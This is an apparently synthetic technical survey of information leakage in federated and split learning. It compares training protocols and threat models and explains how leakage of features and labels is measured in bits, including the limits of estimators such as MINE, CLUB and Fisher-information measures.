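# Information leakage from features and labels shared in federated and split learning, and how it depends on the number of clients

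## What do clients send, and who can read it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners without pooling the data. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client keeps its raw records and sends a server something computed from them, and the server combines what it receives into a shared model. Split learning serves the same purpose by dividing the model in two. The client runs the first part on its own data and sends the output to the server, which runs the rest. Under both schemes the raw data stay with the clients, but anyone who can read what the clients send may be able to infer some of the raw data from it.

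The models are neural networks, stacks of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another using adjustable numbers called parameters. A training sample consists of an input, such as a chest X-ray, and usually a label, such as the diagnosis. One training step runs the sample forward through the layers to get a prediction and compares the prediction with the label to compute an error called the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Moving the parameters a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Here, n is the number of clients, k is the number of samples each client holds, c is the number of classes a label can take, and T is the number of communication rounds.

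### Five training protocols

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client trains the model on its own k samples, with one gradient step or several passes, and returns either the gradient or the changed parameters. Both contain one number for every parameter in the network. The server averages these updates, giving more weight to clients with more samples, and starts the next round.

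The client keeps its inputs and labels, but it uses both to compute the update it sends, so the update carries traces of both. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, but this is weak reassurance. They note in a footnote that when a text model's input is a list of the words present, the non-zero gradients show exactly which words the user typed.

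*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic form of split learning for hospitals. A radiology centre runs a batch of images through its own layers up to the "cut layer", then sends the server that layer's output and the labels. The output is called intermediate features or, in the split learning literature, "smashed data". The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, backpropagates to the cut layer and returns the gradient at that layer. The client then finishes the backward pass through its own layers. This exchange repeats for every batch. When there are several clients, they take turns working with the server.

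Labels may be the most sensitive data a hospital holds, so Vepakomma and colleagues also proposed a U-shaped form, in which the client keeps both the first and last layers and the server runs only the middle ones. The client sends features to the server and receives the server's output. It then makes the prediction, computes the loss from its own labels, and sends gradients back along the same path. The server never receives the labels, but it does receive gradients that depend on them.

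Split federated learning lets clients work in parallel. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) proposes a design with two servers. The main server receives every client's features and labels and returns gradients, as in plain split learning. The "fed server" receives every client's update to the client-side layers, averages the updates and sends the result to everyone, as in federated learning. *FedLite* (2022) identifies uploading the features as a likely bottleneck when batches are large. The design separates the servers so that whoever runs the main server gets the features without the layers that produced them. Thapa and colleagues expect this to make the inputs hard to recover, though less so when the client's part of the network is small. The approach remains in use, and *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) covers it alongside SplitAVG,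 in which institutions send feature maps that a server joins together.

In vertical federated learning, clients hold different attributes of the same people, as a bank and a retailer with customers in common do, whereas the clients discussed so far hold the same kind of record about different people. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The clients first use a cryptographic technique to find the people they share without revealing the others. For each batch of shared people, every client then runs its own model on its own attributes and sends the output to the one client that holds the labels. The label holder combines the outputs, computes the loss and sends each client the gradient with respect to that client's output. The clients also have to send outputs whenever they want a prediction, because none of them has the whole model.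 The observer here is often another participant, since the label holder "plays the role of a server" (*Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning*, 2024).

*Feature-based Federated Transfer Learning* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2024) proposes a method in which each client uploads only once. The server takes a network pretrained on another task, freezes its first layers and broadcasts them. Each client runs each of its samples through the frozen layers once and uploads the resulting features with their labels. The server stores these pairs and trains the remaining layers on them for as many passes as it needs. One upload is enough because the frozen layers always give the same features for the same sample, whereas a gradient goes out of date as soon as the parameters change.

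### Why send features at all

Clients may send features instead of model updates to save bandwidth. The size of a model update grows with the network, while the volume of features grows with the amount of data. Thapa and colleagues calculate the traffic per client for one pass through the data. In federated learning, each client downloads and uploads all W parameters of the network, which moves 2W numbers. Split learning moves 2kq + 2βW, where k is the number of samples per client, q the number of features per sample, and β the share of parameters held by the client. Split learning therefore sends less when k is below (1 − β)W/q, so it suits large networks and clients with little data. In an image task reported by Vepakomma and colleagues, with 100 clients, split learning needed 6 GB per client and federated learning 3 GB; with 500 clients, split learning needed 1.2 GB and federated learning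 2.4 GB.

Clients send much less data still if they upload only once. Wang and colleagues adapted VGG-16, an image-recognition network trained on the large ImageNet collection, to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in c = 10 classes. They spread the 50,000 training pictures over n = 6250 clients, with k = 8 pictures each. The frozen layers turn each picture into 4096 numbers of 32 bits, or 131 kilobits, so all the pictures together take 6.6 gigabits. Federated learning from a random start needed 656,250 uploads of 4.9 gigabits each, or 3216 terabits in total. Per client, that is about one megabit for the single upload and about 515 gigabits for federated learning.

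| Method | Total upload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning, random start | 3216 Tb | 89.42% |
| The same, stopped early | 337 Tb | 86.64% |
| Split federated learning | 2467 Tb | 89.42% |
| Pre-trained network, all layers updated | 949 Tb | 93.75% |
| The same, stopped early | 123 Tb | 86.45% |
| Feature upload | 6.6 Gb | 86.51% |

The ratio of nearly half a million overstates the method's advantage, because it compares a pre-trained network with an untrained one and doesn't account for a three-point gap in accuracy. The fairest comparison is with gradient updates to the same pre-trained network, stopped at the same accuracy. Those updates took 123 terabits, more than 18,000 times as much as the method. Freezing the layers also limits accuracy, since full retraining gained another seven points.

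Labels add very little to the payload. One label among ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, compared with 131,072 bits of features, and Wang and colleagues leave it out of their count. Labels still matter for privacy, because clients upload them in readable form and they may be what a client wants to hide. The server also has to keep the features and labels, which are uploaded only once, for as long as it trains on them, whereas it can discard a gradient after applying it.

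### Who the observer is

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and analyses everything it receives. A malicious server, in the threat model of *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), can also tamper with the training. For example, it can alter the parameters or architecture of the model it sends to clients (*The Federation Strikes Back*, 2024). In split learning, it can also manipulate the gradients it returns, which the client uses to update its layers. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) reviews feature-space hijacking attacks, in which the server uses these gradients to push the client's layers towards features it can already invert. A client in the one-upload protocol accepts no gradients, so the server cannot steer its layers this way, but the client still has to trust the frozen network it downloads.

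Tampering gives an attacker more control, but Khan and Michalas (2025) note in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that passive observation is harder to detect. Passive observation is also easier to analyse in bits, because the protocol then determines how every upload is produced.

Other clients can also be observers. Colluding clients know their own uploads and can subtract them from any total that includes them. *Privacy-Preserving Model Aggregation for Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2023) describes malicious clients who obtain the sum of everyone else's models this way. In the extreme case, a server that colludes with all clients but one can recover the last client's data by subtraction. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) notes this case but sets it aside as hardly realistic when clients are many and scattered.

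An outside eavesdropper has no such inside knowledge, but may have a better view of individual uploads. If the connection is unencrypted, the eavesdropper can read an upload as it leaves the client, before anything downstream has removed the client's name or added the upload to others. Ordinary encryption of the connection prevents this, but the server can still read the upload because it has the key.

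### Named, shuffled or summed

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cem upload the numbers 4, 7 and 4. An observer may have any of three views of this:

- named: Ana 4, Ben 7, Cem 4;
- shuffled: 4, 4 and 7, in random order and without names;
- summed: 15.

An observer with the named view knows exactly what Ana sent. With the shuffled view, an observer who has no reason to tell the three clients apart can say only that Ana sent 4 with probability two thirds. The sum leaves more possibilities open. Leakage can be measured as mutual information, the average number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty. By this measure, leakage cannot increase from each view to the next, because the shuffled list can be made from the named one, and the sum from the shuffled list.

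*Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built at Google in which an independent intermediary shuffles the reports. It strips each report of its arrival time, order and internet address, and holds reports back until it has a large enough batch. Nested encryption stops the intermediary from reading the contents. However, shuffling doesn't change the contents, so an upload with recognisable contents can still reveal who sent it.

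Secure aggregation uses cryptography to give the server the summed view. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a basic scheme in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem hold the values 4, 7 and 4, and everyone counts modulo 100. Ana and Ben agree on 30, Ana and Cem on 12, and Ben and Cem on 51. Ana sends 4 + 30 + 12 = 46, Ben sends 7 − 30 + 51 = 28, and Cem sends 4 − 12 − 51, which is 41. Each number looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum, which is 115, or 15 modulo 100. If a phone dropped out, its masks would not cancel, so in the full protocol clients give one another shares of their secrets, which the remaining clients can use to repair the total. If the scheme were applied to the typed words above, the server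 would learn that somebody used a word, but not who.

Not every protocol can run on every view, since the server must still be able to train:

| Protocol | Are unnamed uploads enough? | Is a sum enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Yes | Yes |
| Split learning, plain or U-shaped | Only with a return path to each client | No |
| Split federated learning: features | Only with a return path to each client | No |
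| Split federated learning: client-layer updates | Yes | Yes |
| Vertical federated learning | No, records must match person by person | Only if the label holder merely adds the outputs |
| Feature-based transfer learning | Yes | No |

The server can't use a sum of features because its layers have to process each sample separately, so shuffling is the remaining option for feature uploads. The one-upload protocol is well suited to shuffling because nothing has to be sent back to the sender.

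How much either view hides depends on what the observer already knows. *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between an observer who knows only the population the data come from and one who knows every client's data except the target's. Shuffling can protect well against the first observer. It does not protect Ana against an observer who already knows Ben's 7 and Cem's 4, because the remaining 4 must be hers. The sum does not protect her either, because the observer can subtract the 7 and the 4 from it.

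### More people, or more about the same people

The effect of adding a client depends on how the data are divided. When they are divided horizontally, each client holds the same kind of record about different people, so a new client brings k samples from new people. Federated averaging and the one-upload protocol assume this division, while split learning can work with either. When the data are divided vertically, a new client brings more attributes of the people already in the table. If a hospital joins the bank and the retailer, the set of people stays the same, but the label holder now receives three matched sets of features about each person instead of two.

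Other clients can therefore help hide one client's data only in the horizontal case, and only if the observer sees the uploads shuffled or summed. If uploads carry names, Ana's reveals just as much whether three clients take part or three million. Does one client's leakage shrink as others join if the names are removed and k is held fixed?

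## How is leakage counted in bits?

Information theory measures leakage in bits. An observer gains one bit from learning the result of a fair coin toss, and less from learning something they could mostly have guessed.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a quantity X is the average uncertainty about it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A label that is equally likely to be any of c = 10 classes has an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If one class makes up 91% of the samples and the other nine make up 1% each, the entropy is only 0.72 bits, because the observer can usually guess the label without seeing any upload.

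The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the observer has seen Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, so there are 3.32 bits of uncertainty about a picture's class. Suppose an upload shows only whether the picture is of an animal. With probability 0.6 it is, and the six remaining classes leave 2.58 bits of uncertainty. With probability 0.4 it is not, and the four remaining classes leave 2 bits. The average is 2.35 bits, so the upload has leaked 0.97 bits.

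Mutual information is also the average of log₂ [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))]. The ratio inside the logarithm compares how often an input x and an upload z occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The average is zero if and only if inputs and uploads are independent. Most methods of estimating leakage start from this form.

Processing an upload cannot add information about the input. Suppose the observer computes W from Z, for instance a reconstructed picture, perhaps using random numbers of their own. The information that Z and W jointly hold about X splits in two ways:

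I(X;Z) + I(X;W|Z) = I(X;W) + I(X;Z|W).

The term I(X;W|Z) is zero because W contains nothing about X that was not already in Z, and I(X;Z|W) cannot be negative, so I(X;W) is at most I(X;Z). This result, the data processing inequality, covers every possible attack. It also applies inside the client's network, where each layer's output is computed only from the output of the layer before it, so deeper features never leak more than shallower ones.

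An attacker who has trained on similar pictures can fill in details that the upload lacks without breaking this rule, because those details come from what the attacker already knew. Leakage counts only what the upload adds to that knowledge, so for an observer who already knows K, it is I(X;Z|K). Prior knowledge can make the leakage smaller. If the observer knows that 91% of a clinic's patients share one diagnosis, there may be only 0.72 bits left to gain. Prior knowledge can also make the leakage larger. Suppose Ana and Ben each hold a random bit, and the server learns only whether the two bits are equal. This reveals Ana's bit completely if the server knows Ben's, and otherwise reveals nothing about it. Su and colleagues therefore measure I(X₁;Z | X₂, …, Xₙ) for an observer who knows everyone else's data.

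### Averages and worst cases

Mutual information is an average, so a low value can hide rare but severe leaks. If one client in a thousand sends an upload that fully reveals a ten-class label, and the other clients' uploads reveal nothing, the mutual information is only 0.0033 bits per upload.

Min-entropy leakage measures how much an upload helps an observer who has one guess at X. The min-entropy of X is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value, and the leakage is how much the min-entropy falls once the observer sees the upload. In the animal-or-vehicle example, the chance of guessing the class rises from 1/10 to an average of 1/5, so the leakage is one bit. This uses the usual definition, which averages the chance of success and then takes the logarithm. Su and colleagues take the logarithm before averaging, which gives 0.97 bits here. Both versions average over the data and the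 uploads, so they depend on an assumed data distribution, as mutual information does.

Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee and assumes nothing about the distribution. A randomised procedure R satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set T of outputs,

Pr[R(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

A small ε means that changing one person's data barely changes what the observer sees, and δ allows a small probability of failure. In the local version, each client randomises its own upload, and the inequality must hold for any two inputs the client might have. For example, a client could send its true bit with probability 3/4 and the opposite bit with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. If the true bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the upload leaks 0.19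 bits. In general, a local guarantee with δ = 0 caps the mutual information at 1.44ε bits for any data, because no upload can be more than e^ε times likelier under one input than it is on average. Low mutual information, however, does not limit ε. The procedure that reveals one label in a thousand leaks very little on average, but it satisfies no finite ε unless δ is at least 0.001.

### Why a trained network breaks the count

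A trained network normally contains no randomness, so the same input always produces the same features. Suppose a client divides its number x by a million and uploads the result. The uploaded number is much smaller than x, but the observer can multiply it by a million and recover every digit of x. If x is continuous, it has infinitely many digits, so the upload leaks infinitely many bits.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that in a large class of networks, the mutual information between the input and any hidden layer is also infinite for almost every choice of weights, even if the layer is much narrower than the input. They assume that at least part of the input's distribution is continuous, and that the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, is either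 smooth and strictly increasing, like the sigmoid, or a leaky ReLU. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because it can map a whole range of inputs to the same zeros. Its leakage is still infinite if any feature varies continuously over some of the inputs.

Digital pictures are discrete, since each pixel takes one of 256 values. For discrete inputs, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, for almost all weights, a network with strictly increasing activations gives different inputs different features. The features then identify the input, so the leakage equals the input's whole entropy. In one of their examples, the input is equally likely to be any of 4096 data points, so every layer leaks exactly 12 bits throughout training. The review *The Information Bottleneck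 Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that such networks can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of their features.

The size of the upload does not usefully limit the leakage either. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3072 pixel values of 8 bits each, so it contains at most 24,576 bits. The features sent in the one-upload protocol are more than five times that size, so they could hold the whole picture.

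An infinite leakage value is correct for an observer with perfect precision and unlimited computing power, but it cannot be used to tell whether one layer is safer to upload than another. The measure is useful only if the upload is noisy or rounded, or if the observer's abilities are limited. Leakage about class labels is always finite because it cannot exceed the label's entropy.

**Noise.** Let x follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the client upload z = x + noise, where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The leakage is

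I(x;z) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²).

With σ = 0.1 the leakage is 3.33 bits, nearly the same as for a ten-class label, so the observer can tell apart about ten levels of x. With σ = 1 it is 0.5 bits, and as σ approaches zero it grows without limit. The observer's best guess is z/(1 + σ²), which pulls the upload towards the mean of zero. The mean squared error of this guess is σ²/(1 + σ²), which is 0.0099 for σ = 0.1 and 0.5 for σ = 1, compared with 1 for an observer who sees no upload.

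Small amounts of noise may reduce accuracy only slightly. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding different amounts of noise inside the networks. The networks made an average of 50 errors without noise, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and 2200 with σ = 0.5. For privacy, though, the noise has to be in what the client sends. If the client uploads clean features and an analyst adds noise only in the calculation, the result does not apply to the features the client uploaded.

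**Rounding.** If a client rounds each of d features to one of L levels, the upload can leak at most d log₂ L bits, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes. With 4096 features and four levels, the limit is 8192 bits. In the example above, a client that sends only the sign of x leaks exactly one bit, and the best guess of x has a squared error of 0.36. If a network computes with low-precision numbers throughout, the exact mutual information can be finite and informative.

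Rounding also has to happen before the upload. Researchers often sort a network's features into bins to estimate mutual information, and the estimate depends on the bin size. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) shows how bins wider than the gaps between clusters of data can push the estimate close to zero. In the example with 4096 data points, Goldfeld and colleagues recovered the true 12 bits only with small bins. They conclude that such estimates measure how tightly the features cluster rather than mutual information.

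Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. Scrambling an upload doesn't change the mutual information if the observer could in principle reverse the scrambling, however long that would take. Analysts can instead count only what a particular kind of attack can extract. For labels, they can train a classifier to predict the label from the upload and measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct class. The label's entropy minus this loss is a lower bound on the true leakage. If a classifier for ten equally common classes has a loss of 0.72 bits on new samples, the uploads leak at least 2.6 bits about the label, and a better classifier might extract more.

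### From bits to reconstruction error

Bits are hard to picture, and people may care more about how closely an attacker can reconstruct an image. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, connect the two. They prove that for an input with d dimensions, the smallest possible mean squared error per dimension satisfies

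error ≥ exp(2H(x|z)/d) / (2πe).

Here H is in nats because it is defined with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.443 bits). For continuous data, H is the differential entropy, which replaces the sum in the definition with an integral. Differential entropy can be negative and depends on the units of x, but the difference between two such entropies still measures information.

The proof combines a few standard facts:

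1. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average of x given the upload, so the smallest error is the variance that remains in x.
2. Among all distributions with the same covariance, which describes how the values vary separately and together, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. A given amount of remaining entropy therefore requires a minimum spread, which the determinant of the covariance matrix measures.
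3. The d-th root of that determinant is at most the average variance per dimension.
4. Averaging over uploads preserves the inequality.

In the example with noise, H(x|z) is −0.889 nats for σ = 0.1 and 1.072 nats for σ = 1. The formula gives 0.0099 and 0.5, which are exactly the errors of the best guess, because the remaining uncertainty about x is normally distributed. When the client sends only the sign of x, the remaining uncertainty is not normal, and the formula gives 0.25, while the error of the best guess is 0.36.

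Each extra bit of leakage per dimension divides this floor by four. But for a picture with 3072 dimensions, an upload that revealed only a ten-class label, a few bits in total, would lower the floor by about 0.15%. A hospital could therefore expose every patient's diagnosis with almost no change in the guarantee about reconstructing the scans, which is one reason to count label leakage separately.

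The floor can also be too low to be useful. If two pixels always have the same value, the differential entropy of the picture is minus infinity, and the floor is zero even before the client has sent anything. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are often nearly equal, so the true smallest error may be far above the floor.

Fano's inequality gives a more direct bound when the observer only has to pick the input from a list of M equally likely candidates. The probability of a wrong choice is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M, where I is the leakage in bits. If 4 bits leak, an observer trying to pick the right picture out of 1024 will be wrong at least half the time.

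### Estimating leakage from samples

For a real network, nobody has a formula for p(x,z), but it is easy to produce samples by running inputs through the client's layers. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced a method known as MINE that trains a second network on such samples:

1. Take a batch of inputs with their own uploads, and another batch in which each input has the upload of a different input.
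2. Let the second network, T, give every pair a score.
3. Compute the average score of the matched pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over the mismatched pairs.
4. Adjust T to increase the result, and repeat.

With exact averages, the result cannot exceed the mutual information, and the two are equal when T is the logarithm of the ratio p(x,z)/(p(x)p(z)), plus any constant. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. On pairs of 20-dimensional normal variables, its estimates were much closer to the true value than those of an older method based on nearest neighbours.

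For privacy, a lower bound is less useful than an upper bound, because a low reading may mean either that little leaks or that T was too weak or poorly trained to find the leak. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Split Learning Framework for Smart Grid Load Forecasting* (Iqbal, Gope and Sikdar, 2024) suggests that a split-learning client could use MINE to decide whether a batch of features is safe to send. A high reading would be a good reason to hold the batch back, but a low one is weak evidence that the batch is safe.

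MINE's scoring network can also fail to converge. In *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied MINE to gradients computed from records of people's age, education, occupation and other attributes. The standard scoring network diverged in every configuration they tried. A redesigned network, which processes each record in the batch with the same small subnetwork before combining the results, converged. Its estimates fell as the federated model trained. Since these gradients contained no noise, the fall probably reflects a change in how much information the scoring network could extract, rather than in how much the gradients contained.

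The average of e^T causes a deeper problem, because rare pairs with very high scores can dominate it and a finite sample may contain none of them. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that even with a perfect scoring network, the variance of MINE's estimate in nats is at least about (2^I − 1)/N for a large number of samples N, where I is the true leakage in bits. Getting the variance down to 1 therefore takes at least about a million samples if the true leakage is 20 bits, and about a trillion if it is 40 bits. Contrastive estimators, which compare each matched pair with the other pairs in its batch, are more stable, but their estimates can never exceed log₂ of the batch size. With a batch of 1024, the estimate is at most 10 bits even if the true leakage is higher.

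Song and Ermon also tested on images whether estimators satisfy three basic rules. Independent images should share no information, processing an image should not increase the information, and two independent copies of a pair should have twice the information of one. None of the estimators passed all the tests. MINE and similar methods failed the doubling test when the information was high. Methods that model the distributions did poorly when the information was low.

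Better estimators cannot remove the problem entirely. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered methods that take N samples and return a lower bound that is correct with 99% confidence for any distribution. They proved that, with probability at least 96%, such a method returns no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. This limit is 38 bits for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and 47 bits for a million samples, while the features of a single picture could leak thousands of bits.

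The argument resembles the birthday paradox. If all N samples are different, we cannot tell from them whether the distribution has an enormous number of possible values or only some multiple of N². The smaller distribution has an entropy of roughly 2 log N, so a method that must be right in both cases cannot give an estimate much higher than that. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the limit to a wider family of measures that replace the logarithm with other functions.

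McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues that seemed to show that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. The proof applied a standard inequality to the scores instead of to their exponentials. In the corrected theorem, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

A proposed alternative is to estimate H(X) and H(X|Z) separately and subtract the second from the first. Both estimates are too high on average, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but it can reach large values that guaranteed lower bounds cannot.

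Samples alone cannot prove that leakage is low. Suppose a fault makes a client send its raw, continuous input once in every hundred million uploads. The mutual information between the input and the upload is infinite, but a million sampled uploads have a 99% chance of not including the fault.

Assumptions about the distribution allow stronger results. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) quotes an error bound for neural estimators that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and grows with the dimension d as d^(3/2), but only for sufficiently regular distributions over a bounded range. Goldfeld and colleagues assume normal noise of known size inside the network. Their error also shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but its constant factor grows exponentially with the number of features. In one experiment,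 their theory required four billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats, but adding samples beyond four million did not change the estimate.

### Upper bounds when the noise is known

A client that adds its own noise knows the exact distribution of the upload for each input, p(z|x), and can use it to calculate an upper bound on leakage, which a privacy guarantee requires. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) proposes one such bound. It is the average of log p(z|x) over matched inputs and uploads, minus the same average over mismatched ones. If uploads depend strongly on inputs, a mismatched upload is very unlikely, so the difference is large. The bound is never below the mutual information and equals it only when the input and upload are independent.

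With normal noise of standard deviation σ on every feature, the CLUB bound in nats is the average squared distance between the clean features of two random inputs, divided by 2σ². In the one-dimensional example, it is 1/σ² nats, while the true leakage grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ². With σ = 0.1, CLUB therefore gives 144 bits when the true leakage is 3.33 bits. The excess grows with the number of features. For 4096 features, each with variance 1 and σ = 0.1, CLUB gives about 590,000 bits, 24 times as much as a CIFAR-10 picture can contain.

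When p(z|x) is unknown, Cheng and colleagues train a network to approximate it, and the result may no longer be an upper bound. It remains one if the approximation is closer to the true joint distribution than to the distribution of mismatched pairs, but that is hard to check with thousands of features. CLUB was originally designed to reduce mutual information during training, and an estimate can work well for that purpose even if it is far too high.

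Cheng and colleagues also discuss an older upper bound, which compares p(z|x) with a fixed reference distribution, often a standard normal. They criticise it as inaccurate because real uploads may look nothing like the reference. In the example, the uploads are quite similar to the reference, and the bound gives 3.33 bits for σ = 0.1 and 0.72 bits for σ = 1, much better than CLUB.

Matching the reference to the mean and covariance of the uploads improves the bound further. It becomes

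I(x;z) ≤ ½ log₂ [det(Σ + σ²I) / det(σ²I)],

where Σ is the covariance of the clean features and the I on the right is the identity matrix. This gives the exact answer in the example. For the 4096 features, it gives at most 13,600 bits, and less if the features are correlated. Xia and colleagues refine the idea by sorting the features into clusters, for instance one per class. They add the entropy of the cluster's identity to the average of the formula within each cluster, and use the result to train networks that leak less. They assume that the features follow a mixture of normal distributions. With the true covariances, however, the bound holds for other shapes too, because a normally distributed signal carries the most information for a given covariance.

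The covariances are hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for 4096 features has 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer samples than features, the estimated matrix has zero variance in some directions, and the supposed upper bound can be too low.

### Fisher information

Fisher information avoids estimating distributions by asking how sensitive the upload is to small changes in the input. The Jacobian J of the client's network is the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every input value. If the client adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to each feature, the Fisher information matrix at an input x is

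F = JᵀJ / σ².

Large entries in the Fisher information matrix F mean that a small change in the input shifts the upload by much more than the noise. The Cramér-Rao bound limits unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions of any given input, averaged over the noise, equal that input. The covariance of their reconstructions is at least F⁻¹.

*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the matrix by the average of its diagonal entries, called dFIL. An unbiased attacker's mean squared error per dimension is at least 1/dFIL. Calculating dFIL requires only the network's derivatives and the noise level, so it avoids the sampling problems of MINE.

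The weakness of this floor is that it assumes an unbiased attacker. In the example, the floor is σ², which is 0.01 for the smaller noise and 1 for the larger. The best guess has lower errors, 0.0099 and 0.5, because it pulls the upload towards the mean, which makes it biased. Real attackers also use what they know about typical pictures. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that if pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker guesses within that range, the squared error cannot exceed 1, whatever the floor. They argue that inputs which are hard for an unbiased attacker to reconstruct should be hard for others too, and their experiments show such a trend. Against biased attackers, 1/dFIL is therefore a way to compare uploads but does not guarantee a minimum error.

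The van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the bound, accounts for the attacker's prior knowledge by adding the Fisher information of the data distribution itself, which is 1 for a standard normal. The floors in the example become 1/(100 + 1) = 0.0099 and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which exactly match the error of the best guess. For real pictures, this bound first requires learning how the probability of a picture changes with each pixel, which is another high-dimensional estimation problem.

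Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, convert Fisher information into a form of entropy. They define leakage as −H(x̂|x), where x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction: the less the reconstruction varies for a given input, the greater the leakage. They then assume that the strongest unbiased attacker reaches the Cramér-Rao bound, with covariance F⁻¹, and that its errors are normally distributed. Averaged over inputs and divided by the number of dimensions, this gives

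FSInfo = −½ ln(2πe) + E[ln det F] / (2d), in nats.

In the example, FSInfo is 0.88 nats for σ = 0.1 and −1.42 nats for σ = 1. Negative leakage is hard to interpret, but adding the entropy of x, 1.42 nats, turns FSInfo into an approximation of mutual information. The table compares it with the other measures.

| Measure | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True leakage | 3.33 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Upper bound, standard normal reference | 3.33 bits | 0.72 bits |
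| CLUB | 144 bits | 1.44 bits |
| FSInfo plus the entropy of x | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Squared error of the best guess | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| Floor from conditional entropy | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| Floor from Fisher information, unbiased attackers | 0.01 | 1 |

The approximation is very accurate when the noise is small but fails when the noise is large. With σ = 2, it gives −1 bit, while the true leakage is 0.16 bits. The method is therefore least reliable when the noise is strong enough to protect a client.

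The definition also requires attackers to be unbiased. If an attacker ignored the upload and always produced the same picture, its output would not vary, so −H(x̂|x) would be infinite even though the attacker had learned nothing.

High dimension also causes a problem when the network produces fewer features than there are input values. Some changes to the input then leave the features unchanged, so the determinant of F is zero and FSInfo is minus infinity, even if the upload reveals most of the picture. Deng and colleagues speed up the calculation by shrinking the pictures first and keeping only the diagonal of F. The diagonal usually gives a finite number, but using it treats the input values as if the upload revealed each one separately, which can only raise the result. For example, if a client uploads the sum of two pixels plus a little noise, this method treats both pixels as exposed,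 although the observer learns only their sum.

Deng and colleagues tested FSInfo by comparing it with the error of an actual reconstruction attack at four possible cut layers in each of two networks. The correlation was 0.99 in both, higher than for dFIL or an estimate of mutual information. Each correlation is based on only four points, and it supports the ranking of the layers more than the number of bits. Halving the noise level σ adds exactly one bit per dimension, or 3072 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. If the client actually adds the noise, this increase reflects a less protected upload, but if the noise exists only in the formula, the analyst can get almost any total by choosing σ.

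## How much of the input can be recovered from intermediate features?

Reconstruction attacks test leakage directly. If an attacker rebuilds more of a picture than anyone could have guessed without the upload, the upload must have leaked at least the difference. Researchers usually report the mean squared error per pixel value. Some also report structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical pictures. The squared error depends on the scale of the pixel values. The same reconstruction has four times the error if pixels run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so errors are safer to compare within a study than between studies.

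### How the attacks work

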